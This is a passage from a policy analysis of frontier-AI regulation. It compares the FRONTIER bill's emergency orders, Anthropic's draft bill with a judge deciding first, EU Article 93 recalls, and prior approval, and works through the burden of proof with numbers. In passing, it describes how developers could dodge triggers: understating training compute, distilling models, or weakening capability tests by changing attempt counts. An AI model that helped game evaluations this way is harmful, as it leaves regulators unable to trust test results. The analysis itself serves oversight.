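Developers can avoid predictive triggers too, often legally, by distilling a larger model or relying more on inference compute. Yew and colleagues add that spreading training across many devices could make compute so hard to measure that a developer has a reasonable excuse for not knowing it crossed the threshold. A developer could also report a false figure.

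A developer would find it hard to hide a large understatement of its training compute. With 10,000 of the chips in the Commission's example, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes nearly eight months, so a developer that reported only half the compute would have to hide nearly four months of chip use from anyone checking its electricity bills. Belfield notes that satellites can often reveal a site's energy source, and that the length of training, the compute, the amount of data and the expected capability should be consistent with one another. An engineer might be able to weaken a capability test just by changing the number of attempts, which would leave no physical trace. False reporting is therefore easier to detect under a predictive trigger, at least before release.

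Developers can also avoid a trigger legally. A regulator may know that a developer used distillation to stay below a compute threshold, because the developer announced it, and still have no violation to pursue. If a developer games a capability test instead, the ability remains in the model, and others who find it can trigger the duty that the developer avoided. This safeguard is weaker if attackers find the ability first, or if the developer never lets outsiders use the model.

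Regulators can also use compute to decide which test results to doubt. If a developer trains a model with ten times as much compute as its previous one and reports no improvement on any dangerous task, that would be a good reason to have someone else repeat the tests. The result might still be real, since individual abilities don't reliably improve with compute.

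## From a finding to a binding order: who decides and on what proof

A worrying test result restricts the use of a model only after someone with legal authority decides that it is serious enough. The law also has to specify what happens to the model while the developer disputes the finding. Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill sets out such a process in detail.

### The first 45 days of an emergency order

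Suppose the outside assessor of one of the largest developers finds that a model can break into power companies' networks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the assessor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only after determining that the developer's protections are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Protections are adequate if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

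The bill gives the Secretary no deadline for acting on a referral. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and can restrict the model of any developer above the compute threshold, including developers too small to need an assessor.

The first step is a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination but no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing that the risk is too urgent to wait. The order can be narrow, such as one that blocks certain users or uses, or allows the model to run only with specified safeguards.

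A narrow order works only if the developer can carry it out. In June, Anthropic had to cut off every user of Fable 5 because it couldn't sort them by nationality. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a rival bill that would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

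A FRONTIER order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs, unless the order says otherwise. The developer therefore can't escape the order by distilling the model into a new one. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it doesn't apply to an unconnected rival that distills the model.

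| Days after the developer receives the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |

If the developer requests a hearing sooner, the order can lapse sooner, seven days after the Secretary's decision. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. Officials who need 60 days to finish a test must therefore decide on the evidence they have or let the developer resume. The time limit protects developers from an indefinite "temporary" ban, but it would work badly for biological risks, where a useful laboratory trial can take many months.

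### The hearing, the final order and the court

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the same department issues the order and judges it.

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules, which use the same phrase as the standard for suspending a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts applied that definition, the government's burden of proof would be fairly light.

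A final order requires a written finding that the risk exists, with the facts and reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This makes decisions more predictable, but it also means that a Secretary who publishes no methods has less to prove. Requiring the Secretary to publish methods would remove that advantage.

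The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. The order must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review the order until it is final. The developer could therefore wait more than six weeks to see a judge, about as long as Mythos Preview took to go from internal use to its first outside partners. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would then hear the case quickly, and the order would normally stay in force in the meantime. The court could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, not whether they would have decided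 the same way. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it, but the threat of up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order probably would.

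The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a different ground, such as export control, might still avoid the hearing and the time limits.

### Anthropic's proposal to ask a judge first

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill uses the same harm thresholds as California law, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

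The main difference from the FRONTIER bill is that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would make the first decision on whether to block the model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm when assessing the risk, but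 listing only the harms of blocking a model could still influence the decision.

Anthropic has a serious argument for involving a judge. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons, and a hearing inside the same department offers limited protection. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the proposal to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Under workplace safety law, the Labor Department must ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger, and the court can act without first notifying the employer. Cimino also acknowledged that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

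Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, while some AI mistakes could be irreversible. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. If a judge could act within hours, the two approaches might be similarly fast, but they would still differ in who has to understand the evidence. A judge who owes the experts no deference has to form an independent view of, say, a virology test.

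The evidence might also be weak. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the developers they evaluate, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Hashim does say the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER bill's.

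Anthropic said it would revise the draft's limits on state law. Cimino also said the blocking power wouldn't replace the government's other national security authorities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by other agencies.

Senate negotiators have discussed an arrangement closer to the FRONTIER bill's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan in which the government could block a model's release and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

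### Restriction and recall in the EU

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses can face the same fines as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

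The Commission can request safety measures if its own evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is a lower standard than proof that the model is dangerous. Article 93 sets no separate standard for withdrawal or recall, although general EU law requires such measures to be proportionate. The article also sets no expiry date, so a restriction could last much longer than a FRONTIER order without a new finding. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but filing a case doesn't automatically suspend it.

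A developer in the EU gains less from a lack of evidence than it would under either American proposal. The Act requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, so it may be in violation if it has nothing to show the Commission. The Commission can also demand documents and access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

### Requiring proof before release

In all these systems, a developer can generally release a model unless someone intervenes. Advocates of prior approval want developers to need permission first. In 2023, Sen. Blumenthal's office proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended that developers of the most advanced systems bear the burden of proving them suitable for release. Independent auditors would have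 authority to prohibit a release.

The best argument for requiring prior approval is that the developer has the model, the test results and the people who understand them, so it can produce evidence more easily than anyone else. Prior approval can also prevent mistakes that no later order can correct, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Drug regulation uses the same approach, but an AI regulator that doesn't know what evidence would be enough might refuse every model, or approve whatever the best-known companies submit.

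The Future of Life Institute published Hamza Chaudhry's proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* on December 4, 2026. The act would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy covered systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. Because testing must come before use, the requirement could also cover models that companies keep in-house.

A law can require developers to test a system without requiring them to prove it is safe. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they comply with a federal evaluation program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer could comply and still get an inconclusive result, so the law has to specify whether that result allows the release.

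| | FRONTIER bill | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge | Commission | Licensing body or authorized auditor |
| Who must prove what | Government: adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | Government: foreseeable and imminent risk | Commission: serious concern, at least for safety measures | Developer: the model is suitable for release |
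| The model during the dispute | Restricted, once the order takes effect | Available until the judge acts | Available until the Commission acts | Unavailable |

### One ambiguous result under both burdens

Suppose a model passes 18 of 50 tasks in a hacking test, and a true pass rate of 40 percent or more would be dangerous. If every pass rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is now about a 30 percent chance that the model's true rate is in the dangerous range.

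Let P be that chance and s the confidence the law requires. If the government has to show danger, it wins when

P ≥ s

If the developer has to show safety, it wins when

1 − P ≥ s

The table applies both rules to the same 18 passes. Courts rarely put numbers on standards of proof, so the percentages are illustrations.

| Confidence required | Government must show danger | Developer must show safety |
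|---|---|---|
| 50% ("more likely than not") | Release | Release |
| 75% | Release | Delay |
| 95% | Release | Delay |

At the 50 percent standard, it doesn't matter who has the burden of proof, because the model is probably below the dangerous level. Neither side can meet the higher standards, so whoever has the burden loses. If nobody has run a test, the burden decides the case under any standard. The developer can release the model if the government has to show danger, but not if the developer has to show safety.

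If the model passed 54 of another 150 tasks, again 36 percent, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to about 13 percent. A developer that had to show safety with 75 percent confidence could then release it.

What a party must prove can matter as much as how certain the proof must be. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, the Supreme Court's lead opinion required the workplace safety agency to show it was more likely than not that workers faced a "significant risk". The agency didn't have to show that workers would probably become ill, and the opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant. A 30 percent chance that a model can take over a power network might therefore count as a "foreseeable and material risk" under the FRONTIER bill, even though the model probably can't do it. The Secretary would still need evidence that the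 ability could lead to a catastrophe of the required size, and that the risk was present or impending.

Neither burden directly addresses whether a delay is worth its cost. Suppose that L is the damage a catastrophe would do, r is the chance that a model above the dangerous level would cause one during the delay, and K is the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

P × r × L > K

If a delay costs $5 million a day, 45 days cost $225 million. With a possible loss of $10 billion,

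0.3 × r × 10,000 > 225, so r > 0.075

A 45-day delay would be worthwhile if a dangerous model had more than a 7.5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe in that time. After the extra tests, that threshold would be about 17 percent. These thresholds support a short order while testers gather more evidence, followed by a harder decision about whether to extend it. They also support Anthropic's view that a judge should consider the cost of an order, provided the judge also considers the expected cost of doing nothing.

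### Legal limits on measured triggers in the United States

American law requires fair notice before the government punishes a company. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside orders against two television networks because the FCC had changed its policy on brief indecency after the programs aired. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), an appeals court threw out a fine because the company couldn't have worked out the EPA's interpretation from its rules.

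This is a problem for a law that fines developers as soon as a model crosses an unpublished threshold. It is less of a problem for emergency orders, because fines begin only after the developer receives an order describing the restrictions. A tripwire based on a classified test could work the same way, with the duty starting when the agency gives the developer the test result in writing.

The Constitution normally requires a hearing before the government takes away property, but the Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, with a hearing afterwards. Mine operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER bill allows 30 days for a hearing decision, so a developer would have a stronger complaint about delay than the mine operators had.

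Congress can let an agency set a threshold if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to pass. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the EPA to set air-quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", without specifying how much pollution was too much. A similar instruction to set an AI alert level safely below a dangerous capability would probably be valid, although some justices want a stricter test.

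Congress should still make the delegation explicit. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a law is ambiguous. The FRONTIER bill's list of rules for the Under Secretary to write doesn't include one defining "imminent catastrophic risk". Judges would therefore decide for themselves what "impending" means, though they would still defer to the Secretary's reasonable technical judgments.

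An agency that wants to change a threshold usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision, which can take a year or more. The agency generally can't apply the new threshold to past conduct unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The FRONTIER bill applies changes to its coverage thresholds only to later obligations.

If a statute imposed duties on any model that crossed a certain score on "METR's current test", METR, a private organization, could change companies' legal duties by replacing the tasks. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding wages and hours for others. The Court has since accepted arrangements in which a private body proposes or administers rules under an agency's control, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It would therefore be safer for METR to propose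 a new test and for an agency to adopt it.

When federal agencies adopt an outside document in a regulation, they must identify a particular edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency adopts them. The document must also be reasonably available to the people it affects, which would be difficult for a secret benchmark.

The FRONTIER bill partly avoids these problems. Its assessors choose their own tests under a government-approved plan that must explain how the tests will keep up with the technology, and they can lose their licenses if their methods become obsolete. A bad result doesn't restrict the model unless the Secretary issues an order. The tests can therefore change quickly without a change in the law, but developers are less certain which results will lead to an order.

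### What Congress should pass

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER bill had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Kelley reported in August that Representative Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Semafor described the Senate talks that month as the only viable route to a law before 2027.

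In November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation:

- mandatory risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in AI companies
- a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors
- government power to slow the most advanced development when it becomes too risky

Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would avoid much of the dispute about proof, because the delay would apply even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and METR's experience with Anthropic's AI-research threshold suggests that developers and reviewers would disagree.

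Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up AI's benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. This position is considerably stronger than the one in the draft his company circulated a few weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about state law and liability but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

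David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is worth taking seriously because large companies can afford audits and evaluators, and can wait 90 days, more easily than a new competitor can. They also employ many of the people who know how to design the tests, so a regulator may come to define safety by those companies' practices, and licensing would then protect the companies that already have licenses.

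High revenue and spending thresholds reduce this danger by exempting small companies, and the speed limit would most restrict the companies with the strongest models. But capture can also make rules too weak. Anthropic's October draft, with its self-certified evaluators and limits on state law, is better evidence of that danger than of a plot to burden start-ups. Sacks's concern is therefore a reason to keep developers from choosing their own evaluators and to let new companies qualify by meeting published requirements.

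In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling models. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks.

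The case for resilience is strongest where blocking a model would only postpone the danger. An American order can't remove a comparable model whose weights a foreign company has published, but a hospital that has patched its software is safer from both models. The hospital can start patching before anyone proves that a particular model is dangerous, and the patches also protect it from human hackers.

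Open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow its bug reports found that repairs take time. Some dangers, such as a new pathogen, are also much harder to defend against than to create. An emergency order could give defenders time to prepare. For a hacking model, the order could end after the operators of the most exposed systems have had a fixed period to repair them. The period would need to be fixed because the developer can't control how quickly those operators work.
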